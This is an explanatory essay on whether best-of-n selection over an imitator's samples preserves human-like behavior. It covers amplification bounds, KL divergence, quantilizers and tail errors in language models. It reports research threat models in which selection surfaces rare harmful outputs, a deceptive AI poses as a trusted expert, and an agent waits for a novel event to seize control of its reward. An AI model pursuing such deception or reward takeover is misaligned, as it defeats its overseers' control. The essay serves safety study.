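# Whether choosing among an imitator's own samples keeps behavior human-like

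## The argument that selection cannot leave human behavior

An imitator is a model that learns to predict what people would write or do. Its users run it by sampling from its predictions. The most familiar kind works on text. Developers train it on a very large body of human writing, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust it until it gives high probability to the token that actually came next. To produce new text, a program picks the next token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the pick is random, the same request can yield a different text each time.

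A base model is a language model that has gone through only this training. In the pipeline described in Lambert's lecture slides on training from human feedback, developers start with a base model, then teach it to follow instructions in a conversational format, and finally tune it on people's preferences. Chat assistants have gone through those later stages, so a base model is the closest thing in practice to a pure imitator of human text.

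An imitator reproduces people's poor work along with their good work. A simple remedy is to draw several outputs and keep the best. Suppose a shop has trained an imitator on its clerks' past letters, and a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The shop's software draws twenty draft replies from the imitator, a second program, the selector, scores each draft for how satisfied the customer is likely to be, and the shop sends the one with the top score. This procedure, which leaves the imitator unchanged, is called best-of-n, and here n is 20. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) defines it as drawing n candidates from the original model and returning one with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

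Almost anything that ranks outputs can serve as a selector, such as a suite of tests for program code. *ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) lists external evaluators, reward models (models that predict how people would rate an output) and voting, in which the most common answer wins. Its own method needs no outside score. It links similar candidates in a graph, splits the graph into clusters and returns a representative text from the dominant cluster. A selector of this type tends to choose what the imitator usually produces. The dispute over human-likeness is mainly about reward models and judges, which choose whatever scores highest, however unusual it is.

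Developers use best-of-n because it improves results. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large study of proofs by language models, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each of 134 problems, and ranking them and keeping the top one raised accuracy by 17%. Drawing more samples can solve more problems. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested a small reasoning model on hard graph-coloring puzzles. It solved 12% of them in one attempt, but with 2,048 attempts per puzzle it found at least one correct answer to every puzzle. A selector that can recognize a correct coloring would solve every puzzle by choosing from those attempts. Neither model is a pure imitator, but the procedure is the same.

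### The support argument

Christiano, in *Against mimicry*, describes the simplest version of a safe imitator: a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". That rules out an elaborate scheme to take over the world, for example, unless the user would hatch one. The support argument extends this assurance to a copycat with a selector on top. The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives more than zero probability, and the argument runs as follows:

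1. The imitator's outputs are human-like.
2. Selection returns only outputs that the imitator produced.
3. Therefore, what selection returns is human-like.

The premise about selection is always true. Best-of-n "preserves support", in Wahi's words, because every output it returns was a sample from the original model. Even a badly designed score cannot make the shop send a letter that was not among the twenty drafts. Reinforcement learning is less confined in practice, because it adjusts the model itself towards higher scores and can turn a behavior the original model almost never showed into a routine one.

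The commenter davidad made a subtler case for selection in response to Buck's 2022 post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*. Human raters, davidad argued, give too much credit to answers that look well reasoned. In ordinary human text, answers that look well reasoned also tend to be coherent and consistent with other information, and a model trained on such text keeps some of that correlation. Reinforcement learning on ratings optimizes for the appearance alone and so breaks the correlation. Filtering finished outputs preserves it, so the outputs that pass are more likely to be coherent and consistent too. Buck accepted the points about raters and human text but was unsure of the rest.

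The argument's weak point is its premise that the imitator's outputs are human-like. This can mean that typical outputs are human-like or that all of them are. The evidence usually supports only the first claim, since it comes from someone reading a few dozen or a few thousand samples and finding nothing odd. The conclusion needs the second claim, because a selector picks the output that stands out, not a typical one. Checking fifty random outputs reveals little about the one a selector would pick from twenty thousand.

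Taken literally, the claim about all outputs is false of any ordinary language model. Such a model computes its probabilities with the softmax function, which never gives a token exactly zero, so every finite text that the generation rules permit has positive probability, as Wu and colleagues point out. The support of the shop's imitator contains sensible letters, but also a letter that repeats "sorry" nine hundred times, so staying inside the support excludes almost nothing. Some software discards the least likely tokens before each pick, which shrinks the support, but no rule of that kind checks whether a person would have written the result. Wahi calls literal support "usually the wrong distinction". The chance that best-of-n finds a rare output depends on how probable that output was to begin with and on the number of draws.

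Opponents of the support argument reply that strong selection picks out these rare outputs, because a mistake that no person would make can still earn a very high score. LawrenceC, another commenter under Buck's post, gave the example of a million normal sentences, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence that scores 100,000. Keeping only sentences that score above 99 raises the adversarial sentence's chance of appearing from one in a million to about one in 10,000.

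In a similar objection to davidad, Erik Jenner argued that strong enough filtering can destroy the helpful correlations too. davidad doubted this, expecting some of the answers people approve of most to be among the most useful. Jenner came to agree that training on ratings looks worse than filtering, and thought the key question was how much selection pressure people apply.

### Imitation with no selector added

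The most developed case for the safety of imitators considers only imitators themselves. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that seized control and then allowed extinction would therefore be, on both counts, "an extremely poor imitation of any human", and easy to tell from one. Since an advanced imitator will likely imitate well, they conclude that it will very likely not do this. On their argument, anyone who disagrees must explain carefully how training an imitator to be indistinguishable from humans could produce behavior so unlike theirs.

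Most of the paper rebuts six such accounts. Several of them involve a goal-directed subroutine inside the predictor that hijacks its output. Cohen and Hutter answer one of these by arguing that, to predict people, a predictor must simulate human planning, which is "a bit lazy, pretty high quality", and not the kind of planning that commandeers every available resource. In another account, which they find in a short story by Gwern Branwen, an imitator comes to treat its own past actions as the origin story of a superintelligence and continues the plot. They reply that human authors do not know how to take over the world, so an author would describe the conquest at a high level, and a good imitation of that author would contain no plan that works.

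This last answer depends on there being no selector. Humans cannot write plans that work, and nearly all samples from a good imitator will fail too. But a selector that scored an enormous number of samples by whether the plan would succeed would be searching for a rare exception. A feasible number of samples may or may not contain one, and the quality of the imitation alone is no longer enough to rule it out.

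An earlier theorem shows the same limit formally. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) studies an imitator that starts with no knowledge and can query a demonstrator, the person or policy it is learning to copy, but does so rapidly less often. The paper proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, its likelihood has an upper bound when the imitator acts instead. If the event is dangerous, this bound makes the imitator relatively safe. But the event can still happen, and choosing among n draws can multiply a small probability by as much as n, so a bound that is low enough for one draw may be too high for a million.

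Cohen and Hutter close by contrasting imitators with reinforcement learning agents and other long-term planners, which developers train "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". Best-of-n falls between the two, because developers train the imitator to be human-like and the selector then chooses among its samples by competence.

The same two researchers, with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, study a related mix of imitation and optimization in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025). Their optimizer is a reinforcement learning agent that is penalized for straying from a purely predictive base model. They show that when the base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy, the penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent. The result does not transfer directly to best-of-n, which is a different kind of optimization.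 But it does mean that two leading defenders of plain imitation are not confident in every system built on an imitator.

### Three meanings of "human-like"

The support argument also uses "human-like" without a definition. The word has at least three meanings here:

- **Possible for a person:** some person could have produced this output.
- **In human proportion:** people produce outputs like this about this often.
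- **Indistinguishable in bulk:** someone who receives many outputs together cannot tell them from human ones.

Suppose the shop's clerks offer a full refund plus a gift voucher in 5% of cases like the broken lamp, and the imitator's drafts match that rate. The selector scores for customer satisfaction, so it ranks a letter offering a voucher above any other. With twenty drafts per complaint, the chance that at least one offers a voucher is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%, so the shop now offers vouchers in about 64% of its replies. A clerk might have written any one of those letters word for word, but the proportion is nearly thirteen times the human one. Anyone who compared a hundred of the shop's replies with a hundred letters by clerks would see the difference at once. This happens even though none of the drafts was defective and the selector measured what it was set up to measure.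 It can still harm the shop, which may be able to afford vouchers for one complaint in twenty but not for about two in three.

Comparing many letters at once also reveals much weaker selection. If the voucher rate had risen only from 5% to 8%, no single letter would reveal the change. But a thousand letters would contain about 80 vouchers, whereas clerks would have offered about 50, and chance alone seldom moves the clerks' count by more than about 14.

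Christiano gave an example in which each of an imitator's acts is one a person might perform, but the proportions are wrong, even though no selector is involved. A person stacks blocks in about three seconds, succeeding 95% of the time and toppling the pile otherwise. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. By many natural measures of closeness, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, because the person never succeeds slowly. Any one of these failures could be the person's, but a hundred in a row would not be believable from someone who succeeds 95% of the time. Christiano concluded that training an algorithm to imitate a person does not guarantee that it will do only what the person would do.

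So the support argument establishes at most that the selected draft is human-like in the sense of being possible for a person, and only when a person could have written every draft the selector chooses from. This will usually be true of twenty drafts from a good imitator. It becomes less certain as the number of drafts grows, because imitators also give a little probability to things no person would do.

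Behavior can be human-like in any of the three meanings and still be unsafe. People write threats, fraudulent invoices and bad medical advice, and a faithful imitator of people in general will produce all of these at roughly human rates. A selector that rewards persuasiveness could repeatedly return human-like letters of the kind a con artist writes. Cohen and Hutter avoid most of this difficulty by limiting their claim to extinction, an outcome very few people would accept. Even for extinction, the historical record is weak evidence of what people would do if they could control all of humanity, because nobody has ever been able to.

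## How much n draws can amplify a rare output

A weaker form of the support argument holds for every imitator and every selector: best-of-n cannot make any output more than n times likelier.

Suppose the imitator rarely produces a certain kind of output, such as a letter promising the customer a new lamp every month for life, and let e be the probability that a single draft is of this kind. Best-of-n can return such a letter only if at least one of the n drafts contains the promise. A single draft lacks it with probability 1 − e, and n independent drafts all lack it with probability (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>, so at least one contains it with probability 1 − (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. This is at most ne, because the probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. The amplification factor, which is how many times more likely an output is after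 selection than before it, is therefore at most n.

The proof holds for any selector that must return one of the n drafts, whether it is a careful judge, a broken reward model or an adversary who wants the worst letter sent. The table gives the highest possible chance that selection returns the rare output, for three values of e.

| Probability in one draw (e) | n = 20 | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
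|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 0.2% | 9.5% | nearly 100% |
| One in a million | 0.002% | 0.1% | 63% |
| One in a billion | 0.000002% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

If each draft has a one-in-a-million chance of being the bad letter, a shop that chooses among a thousand drafts would send that letter at most once in a thousand replies, which is still a useful assurance. With a million drafts there is almost no assurance, because the chance of sending it can be as high as 63%. The chance doesn't reach 100% because a million drafts contain one such letter on average, but some batches contain several and others contain none. These figures are for a single selection, and the risk grows with repeated selections.

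### When selection comes close to the limit

The higher the selector ranks an output, the closer its amplification comes to n. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) gives a formula for when each individual output is very rare, as long texts are. If a share Q of the imitator's outputs score lower than a given output, best-of-n multiplies that output's probability by nQ<sup>n−1</sup>.

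With twenty drafts, the top-scoring letter becomes 20 times as likely. A letter that beats 99% of the others becomes 16.5 times as likely, and one that beats 90% becomes 2.7 times as likely. A letter in the middle of the ranking becomes about 0.00004 times as likely. Only letters in roughly the top 15% become more likely.

An error therefore becomes nearly n times as common if it scores above almost everything else and is rare even among n drafts. The voucher letters also scored highest, but they were already too common for twenty drafts to multiply their share by 20. If the score is unrelated to the error, the error stays at rate e however many drafts the shop draws. If the selector ranks the error below everything else, the shop sends it only when all n drafts contain it, which happens with probability e<sup>n</sup>.

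Wahi works through an example with five possible outputs, in which a flawed selector gives its top score to the rarest. That output has a probability of 0.5% and a true quality of only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Selection helps at first because it mostly replaces poor common outputs with better ones. Average true quality rises from 0.31 with one draw to 0.68 with eight. But with a hundred draws, the selector returns the rarest output 39% of the time, and average quality falls to 0.29, slightly worse than a single random draw. With a thousand draws, it returns that output over 99% of the time. The output is then amplified about 200 times rather than 1,000, because an output that starts at 0.5% cannot become more than 200 times likelier.

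### The bound starts from the imitator's errors

The e in these calculations is the imitator's probability, which may be quite different from the human probability. Perhaps no clerk would ever promise a lamp every month for life, so the human probability of such a letter is zero. The imitator's probability is never exactly zero, so using the human figure in the bound would wrongly imply that selection can never produce the letter, since n times zero is zero. If the imitator writes such a letter once in a million drafts, a million draws can make it the most common reply the shop sends.

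The bound limits how far selection departs from the imitator. It limits the departure from people only to the extent that the imitator's rare outputs match theirs. To use the bound as a safety argument, the shop needs an estimate of e, and reading samples is a slow way to get one. If the shop reads 3,000 drafts and finds no promise of monthly lamps, it can be 95% confident that e is below about one in 1,000. For best-of-20, that puts the chance of sending such a letter below 2%. For best-of-1,000, the chance could still be as high as 63%. As a rule, the shop has to read many times more drafts than the selector will choose from.

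### Why a small KL divergence can hide a large amplification

Researchers more often describe the strength of selection by its KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For best-of-n, this is the logarithm of the amplification factor, averaged over the outputs that selection returns. When each output is very rare, the average is log n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is 2.0 for 20 draws, 5.9 for a thousand and 12.8 for a million.

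Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers have used it as if it were exact. Their counterexample is a model that outputs heads or tails with equal probability, and a selector that scores heads higher. After selection, heads has probability 1 − 1/2<sup>n</sup>, which is always less than twice its original probability. The true divergence therefore stays below log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula overestimates the divergence because it ignores repeated outputs. Once one draw has come up heads, further draws can't improve the selection.

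Repeats hardly matter for long texts. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. If no letter has a probability above one in a billion, the error for a thousand draws is less than 0.002 nats. Gui and colleagues also conclude that the formula is nearly exact for language models.

Even an exact KL divergence is a poor measure of how much selection amplifies rare errors, because it averages over everything that selection returns. Suppose a selector scores any letter that promises monthly lamps as 1 and every other letter as 0, and breaks ties at random. With a thousand drafts, the chance of sending such a letter rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand, which is nearly the largest amplification possible. The KL divergence is only about 0.006 nats, because 999 of every 1,000 letters sent are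 ordinary drafts. Best-of-20 with a selector that ranks every letter has a divergence over 300 times larger, although it cannot make any letter more than 20 times as likely.

The KL figures for larger n are similarly misleading. Going from a thousand to a million draws only slightly more than doubles the formula's value, from 5.9 to 12.8 nats, but it raises the highest possible chance of returning a one-in-a-million error from 0.1% to 63%.

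Wahi shows that a larger shift in the output distribution can be safer than a smaller one. If three outputs are equally likely and the selector overrates one of them, moving most of the probability to one of the other two gives a divergence of 0.28 nats and makes the overrated output rarer. A small shift towards the overrated output gives a divergence of only 0.013 nats but raises its share from 33% to 40%.

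A limit on KL divergence restricts how much the selector's average error can grow. In Wahi's version of this standard result, the growth is at most M√(KL/2), where M is the distance between the selector's largest overestimate and its largest underestimate. But the average error can never change by more than M, so the result is informative only below 2 nats, which the best-of-n formula passes at n = 20.

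### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a safer kind of agent based on limiting the amplification factor. She called it a quantilizer, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the design. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, for instance actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It sorts the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10%. When q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the trusted distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it comes closer to always choosing the best action in that distribution.

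A 0.1-quantilizer makes each action in the top 10% ten times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution and never chooses actions below the cutoff. In general, a q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely. If no action has a negative cost, the same limit applies to expected cost, because expected cost is the sum over all actions of probability times cost. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of the trusted distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

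This bound holds even for costs that nobody has thought of or written into the utility function. If the imitator's letters cause an average of $2 of unnoticed harm each, letters from a 0.05-quantilizer cause at most $40 each on average.

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility of any rule that keeps expected cost within 1/q times the original for every possible non-negative cost. In the worst case, all the cost falls on the action whose probability has grown by the largest factor, so a rule meets the limit only if no action's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q. To maximize expected utility within that limit, the rule raises the best action's probability as far as allowed, then the next best's, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

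One objection to agents that aim for good enough results is that they might build or hire a maximizer, which would certainly deliver such results. MIRI notes that a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer makes any output at most ten times as likely, so if a person would delegate to a maximizer once in a million cases, the quantilizer would do so at most once in 100,000.

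LessWrong's topic entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as "more of a theoretical tool" than a practical design. Best-of-n is a convenient approximation to it, with n corresponding to 1/q. Both best-of-20 and a 0.05-quantilizer can make an output at most 20 times as likely as it is in a single draw. The quantilizer takes all of its outputs from the top 5% by score, while best-of-20 favors high scores more gradually and takes 64% of its outputs from that top 5%.

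For the same limit on amplification, the quantilizer's average output beats 97.5% of the imitator's outputs, while best-of-20's beats about 95%. Gui and colleagues reach a different ranking because they hold KL divergence fixed instead. They find that best-of-n is then essentially the best rule available, meaning that its outputs beat the original model's as often as possible. A developer worried about one rare disaster has more reason to limit the largest amplification, as the quantilizer does, than KL divergence.

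### What the cost guarantee assumes

The guarantee is relative to the trusted distribution, so it is only as good as that distribution. According to MIRI, quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what the theorem requires of the losses. Carey splits an action's true value into the proxy score, which the designer wrote down, and a hidden part, which the designer left out. If the hidden part can only be a loss, and the people who demonstrate the task lose at most k on average, then a q-quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q, and no other rule has a better guarantee.

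If the hidden part can be a gain as well as a loss, with no limit on either, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Suppose 1% of the imitator's letters each lose the shop $10,000 in a way the selector cannot detect, and another 1% each gain it $10,000. The average hidden cost is zero, so auditing average results would not reveal a problem. But a selector that happened to rank the losing letters first and the profitable ones last would, with twenty drafts, send a losing letter 18% of the time. The average loss would be about $1,800 per letter, which could not be predicted by multiplying the original average, since any multiple of zero is zero.

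Carey shows that if hidden losses have a known ceiling but hidden gains do not, a quantilizer is again not the best choice. Either pure imitation or pure optimization has the better guarantee, depending on the size of the ceiling.

Carey's version of the theorem allows individual losses to be arbitrarily large, provided that their average under the demonstrations is at most k. This partly answers the common objection that the guarantee fails if a single action can do unlimited hidden damage. The objection is still serious in practice, because nobody can measure that average by sampling. A letter that has a one-in-a-billion probability and does a trillion dollars of damage adds $1,000 to the average cost per letter, but no affordable audit would find it. The bound for ten draws is ten times this average, so it is unknown too.

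### Carey's experiment

Carey also tested quantilization in three simulated games, each with a proxy score that differs from true performance.

- In Mountain Car, a car sits between two hills and should reach the finish line quickly. The proxy score rewards it for being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot should stay up and travel forward. The proxy score rewards it for leaning forward.
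- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score. True performance subtracts a penalty for a known trick, which is to trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely.

People supplied 901 demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. For each game, Carey trained one neural network to imitate all the demonstrations and trained the quantilizers, with values of q from 0.5 to 0.01, to imitate only those with the best proxy scores. For comparison, a reinforcement learning agent in each game maximized the proxy score directly.

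The reinforcement learning agent earned a high proxy score in all three games but performed badly at the real task. It stayed on the right-hand hill in Mountain Car, leaned forward and fell over in Hopper, and trapped the ball in Video Pinball. The quantilizers outperformed it in all three games. In Hopper the 0.01-quantilizer was also substantially better than the imitator, but quantilizers with larger q were only slightly better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator.

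The quantilizers did best in Hopper, which theory did not predict. The cost theorem applied only in Video Pinball, because the hidden part there could only be a penalty. Carey points out that a trained network only approximates the ideal quantilizer and learns from a sample of demonstrations, so the guarantee need not hold.

The experiment also doesn't test the main worry about best-of-n, which is that selection will find errors no person would make. Carey's quantilizers selected among human demonstrations and then imitated the winners, so every candidate was something a person had done. Best-of-n selects after the imitation, from a pool that can include the imitator's own errors. The results are good evidence that mild selection is safer than direct optimization of a bad score, but they provide little evidence about how often selection finds such errors.

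### Does more power always cost safety?

The researcher Adam Jermyn argued in the forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that a quantilizer built on an imitator gains power only by giving up safety. His imitator is a language model whose prompt introduces a good person who wants to accomplish some task and is about to describe how. A single sample is about as capable as a random good person. It is very unlikely to contain a plan for taking over the world and equally unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both have low probability under the trusted distribution.

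Drawing more samples and keeping the best makes both kinds of rare output easier to obtain. Jermyn saw two dangers in this. The samples may come to represent ever more capable people, who are less and less like the people whose behavior justified the trust. Or the search may find something that is not a person, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant and well-meaning biologist. Jermyn added that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the amount of optimization, so a thousand samples give about 10 bits of it and a million give only about 20.

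If the imitator succeeds at a task one time in ten, thirty draws will include a success 96% of the time, and the amplification bound limits the chance of selecting a one-in-a-million error to at most 0.003%. If the imitator succeeds only once in a million attempts, a similar chance of success takes about three million draws, and the bound on the same error rises to 95%. Selection therefore has a useful guarantee only when successes are much more common than the errors it must avoid.

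Gains in ordinary quality also shrink quickly as n grows. Beirami and colleagues prove that a best-of-n output beats a fresh sample from the original model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as measured by the selector. That limit is 95.2% for 20 draws and 99.9% for a thousand, so the extra 980 draws add less than five percentage points while the limit on amplification rises fiftyfold. There is little reason to accept that much more amplification for routine letters, but there may be no alternative for a problem that the imitator solves once in a thousand attempts.

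But Jermyn's conclusion applies to the guarantee and doesn't necessarily apply to behavior. A selector that only checks whether a proof is valid could make valid proofs far more common without making an unrelated error more likely. More power reduces safety in practice when dangerous outputs also score well. In Jermyn's deceptive biologist example, they would, because a sample that represents a superhuman AI could be the best answer to a question people cannot solve.

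Several readers replied to the post. One agreed with the trade-off but said that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems not based on imitation, in cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering, and were never meant to make imitators safer. This reader thought the statistical trade-off mattered fairly little compared with the risk of an unsafe training distribution, and suggested training a second model on the filtered outputs to avoid the extra computation. Another raised the objection about unlimited hidden harm. Jermyn accepted it and doubted that useful limits on that harm exist.

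A third reader suggested training the model on its own outputs, so that its version of a fairly good biologist would gradually improve without anyone having to ask for a superhuman one. Jermyn thought this might avoid a sudden jump to imitating a deceptive AI, but he was not very reassured, because a gradual path could also lead from a typical person to a dangerous model.

### An unusual prompt is also a strong selection

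Jermyn's scheme uses a prompt as well as sampling, and a prompt can select more strongly than any practical number of draws. In a short forum post, Carey wrote that language models can count as quantilizers, but with very weak guarantees. The effective q is the likelihood that a person would have written the prompt, which is extremely small for most prompts.

A prompt can amplify rare text for the same reason that selecting the top fraction of a ranking can. A model that continues a prompt is, in effect, sampling from the documents that begin with that prompt. If one document in ten million begins that way, a kind of text that is rare overall can be up to ten million times more common among these documents. Choosing the best of twenty continuations can then multiply its probability by up to another twenty, for a total factor of up to 200 million. A model that is safe on average over all human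 text could therefore behave very differently after one strange opening.

A prompt's effect is usually much smaller than this limit, and the prompt's length is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Wahi points out that a one-line instruction can change a model's behavior substantially, while a long addition may change little. Jermyn's example shows how a small change can matter. Describing the imagined author as "extremely capable" as well as good brings out better work, but also raises the odds of a bad outcome.

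A developer can measure e with the prompt already in place, so that only the factor of n remains in the calculation. But the measurement then holds only for similar prompts. If the shop estimates how often its drafts go wrong for complaints about broken lamps, that estimate does not cover an unusual request, such as a complaint written in verse, which the shop first sees when it has to answer it.

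## Why an imitator gives probability to things no person would do

Selection multiplies the imitator's probability of an error, so the safety of best-of-n depends on how much probability the imitator gives to outputs that people would never produce. In a language model, the softmax function keeps this probability above zero. The network computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, which can be any finite number. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, which always gives a positive number, and divides each result by the total. A token that scores 20 points below the highest-scoring token is about two billionths as likely.

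As Wahi argues, the practical question is how small the probability of a non-human output is. Ordinary training does little to reduce that probability.

### What the training loss penalizes

Developers train an imitator to reduce its loss, which for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the imitator gave to the token the person wrote. The average loss is lowest when the imitator's probabilities equal the human ones, and any excess over that minimum is the KL divergence from the human distribution to the imitator's. This divergence weights each outcome by how often people produce it. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, point out that it therefore heavily penalizes an imitator for missing tokens that people write, because the loss on such a token approaches infinity as the imitator's probability for it approaches zero. There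 is no comparable penalty for giving probability to tokens that no person would write.

Suppose that at some point in a letter, the shop's clerks write "refund" 90% of the time, "replacement" 9.9% and "voucher" 0.1%. One imitator gives the two common words about the right probabilities but gives "voucher" only one in a billion, so its excess loss is 0.013 nats. A second imitator keeps all three words in the right proportions but puts 1% of its probability on words no clerk would write there, so its excess loss is 0.010 nats. The second scores better by this measure, even though it writes nonsense one time in a hundred and the first only misses a word clerks use one time in a thousand.

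The penalty is almost zero for rarer errors. If an imitator gives one-in-a-million probability to a letter nobody would write, its loss rises by about a millionth of a nat. The increase is the same whether the letter contains a harmless misspelling or promises the customer a new lamp every month for life, because the loss depends only on the probability taken away from what people do write. Training therefore provides almost no incentive to remove an error that would probably appear at least once in a million samples.

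An imitator could avoid the problem by learning exactly which words people never use in each context. Hewitt and colleagues consider this difficult because language is complex. The alternative is to hedge by giving every word a little probability, and they suggest that the usual way of training encourages this. Developers often go through the training text only once, so at each step the model has to allow for unexpected words in text it has not seen.

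### A coin that the person never lets land on heads

Because the loss is one-sided, a policy can be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to the person, without the policy being close to the person. Cohen and colleagues prove this in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* with a two-outcome example. A trusted person always chooses tails, but the imitator chooses heads 0.5% of the time. The divergence from the person to the imitator, which is the one training reduces, is only 0.005 nats.

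Suppose a policy copies the imitator exactly. Its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes chooses heads and the person never does. If two towns are each a mile from a third, they are at most two miles apart, but KL divergence has no such rule. For any positive limit ε up to 1, an imitator that chooses heads with probability ε/2 keeps the person's divergence from the imitator and the policy's divergence from the imitator within ε, while the policy's divergence from the person is infinite.

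A selector that scores heads above tails would almost always return heads when choosing among a thousand samples, even though the imitator's training loss was nearly perfect.

### Errors that remain when the data are clean

Some misplaced probability would remain even if the training text contained no mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves this by using a text generator as a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the generator gives it more than a certain probability. The classifier is tested on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. If the possible errors far outnumber the valid statements and the generator is well calibrated, the generator's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's. So when nothing in the training text separates true statements from false ones, the classifier does badly and a well-calibrated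 generator must produce errors.

Birthdays are a good example because no pattern predicts them. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a base model will make errors on at least 20% of birthday facts. When the researchers asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

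An imitator of the shop's letters would have the same problem with shipping dates. A clerk who does not know when an order shipped can look it up. An imitator without access to the records has learned mainly that such letters contain a date, so it makes one up. The letter looks human, but no clerk who had checked the order would have written it.

A language model could avoid these errors by answering a fixed list of questions and replying "I don't know" to everything else, but it would imitate human text poorly. Kalai and colleagues show that reducing the usual training loss pushes a base model towards calibration, and that a calibrated model must make errors on facts it could not learn.

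Measuring how much probability an imitator misplaces in its tail is hard because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by using an artificial language in which they could compute the exact probability of any sentence. To create it, they trained a model of the GPT-2 family on 1.5 million web sentences and treated its output as the language. They then trained new models on a million sentences of this language and tested them on 500,000 others.

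The new models gave genuine sentences too little probability, especially the rarer ones. To find where the missing probability had gone, the researchers damaged sentences with up to 30 random swaps, deletions, insertions and substitutions. The models gave too much probability to the badly damaged, ill-formed sentences.

Training on 30 million sentences reduced the shortfall, but the improvement leveled off before closing it. The models were tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect may be very different in today's models. But the test was easier than learning English, because the GPT-2 learners had the same architecture as the speaker they were imitating. LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial language may have had less structure than a natural one.

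### Why new situations favor simple behavior

An imitator has the least evidence in situations that its training data do not cover. Cohen and colleagues study an idealized imitator that handles this by considering every computer program that might be producing the person's actions. A program's starting weight halves with each additional bit of length. The imitator then reweights the programs according to how well they predicted what the person did. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and no real computer can carry it out in full.

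Suppose the shop has such an imitator and receives its first complaint in verse. One program that fits the clerks' past letters is "answer politely". Another is "answer politely until a complaint arrives in verse, then promise the customer anything". Both programs made the same predictions for every earlier letter, so their relative weights depend only on their lengths. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, the second program has about a millionth of the first one's weight. The imitator must then give a corresponding probability to promising the customer anything, even if no clerk would ever do that. More complicated deviations need longer instructions and receive less weight, so simple deviations are the hardest to rule out.

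The paper's Theorem 1 applies this reasoning to an agent that maximizes reward under a KL penalty. Once any event happens for the first time, there is a policy that stays fairly close to the imitator and earns nearly the highest reward available under the imitator's own model of the world. The policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at most roughly the combined length of three programs plus a small constant. One program computes the reward, another recognizes the event, and the third computes a number that combines the reward target with the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant covers the code for searching through possible actions.

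This limit does not depend on how safely the people in the training data behaved or how long the agent acts. If an agent's goal is to maximize the sum of its rewards, the program for that goal is very short. Cohen and colleagues worry that a capable agent with this goal could wait for a simple new event and then switch to a plan for taking control of its own reward, with only a modest increase in KL divergence.

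More training data helps very slowly. As the record grows, fewer simple events remain that have never occurred, so the agent has to wait for a more complex new event. But the researchers prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

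The theorem is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's case for the safety of plain imitators, because a behavior with a tiny probability will hardly ever appear unless something selects for it. The theorem also assumes that the imitator hedges properly, which real networks may not do. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, examined networks that imitate experts on physical control tasks, including opening a door with a simulated robotic hand. The spread of the networks' predicted actions should have widened far from the demonstrations, but it shrank almost to zero.

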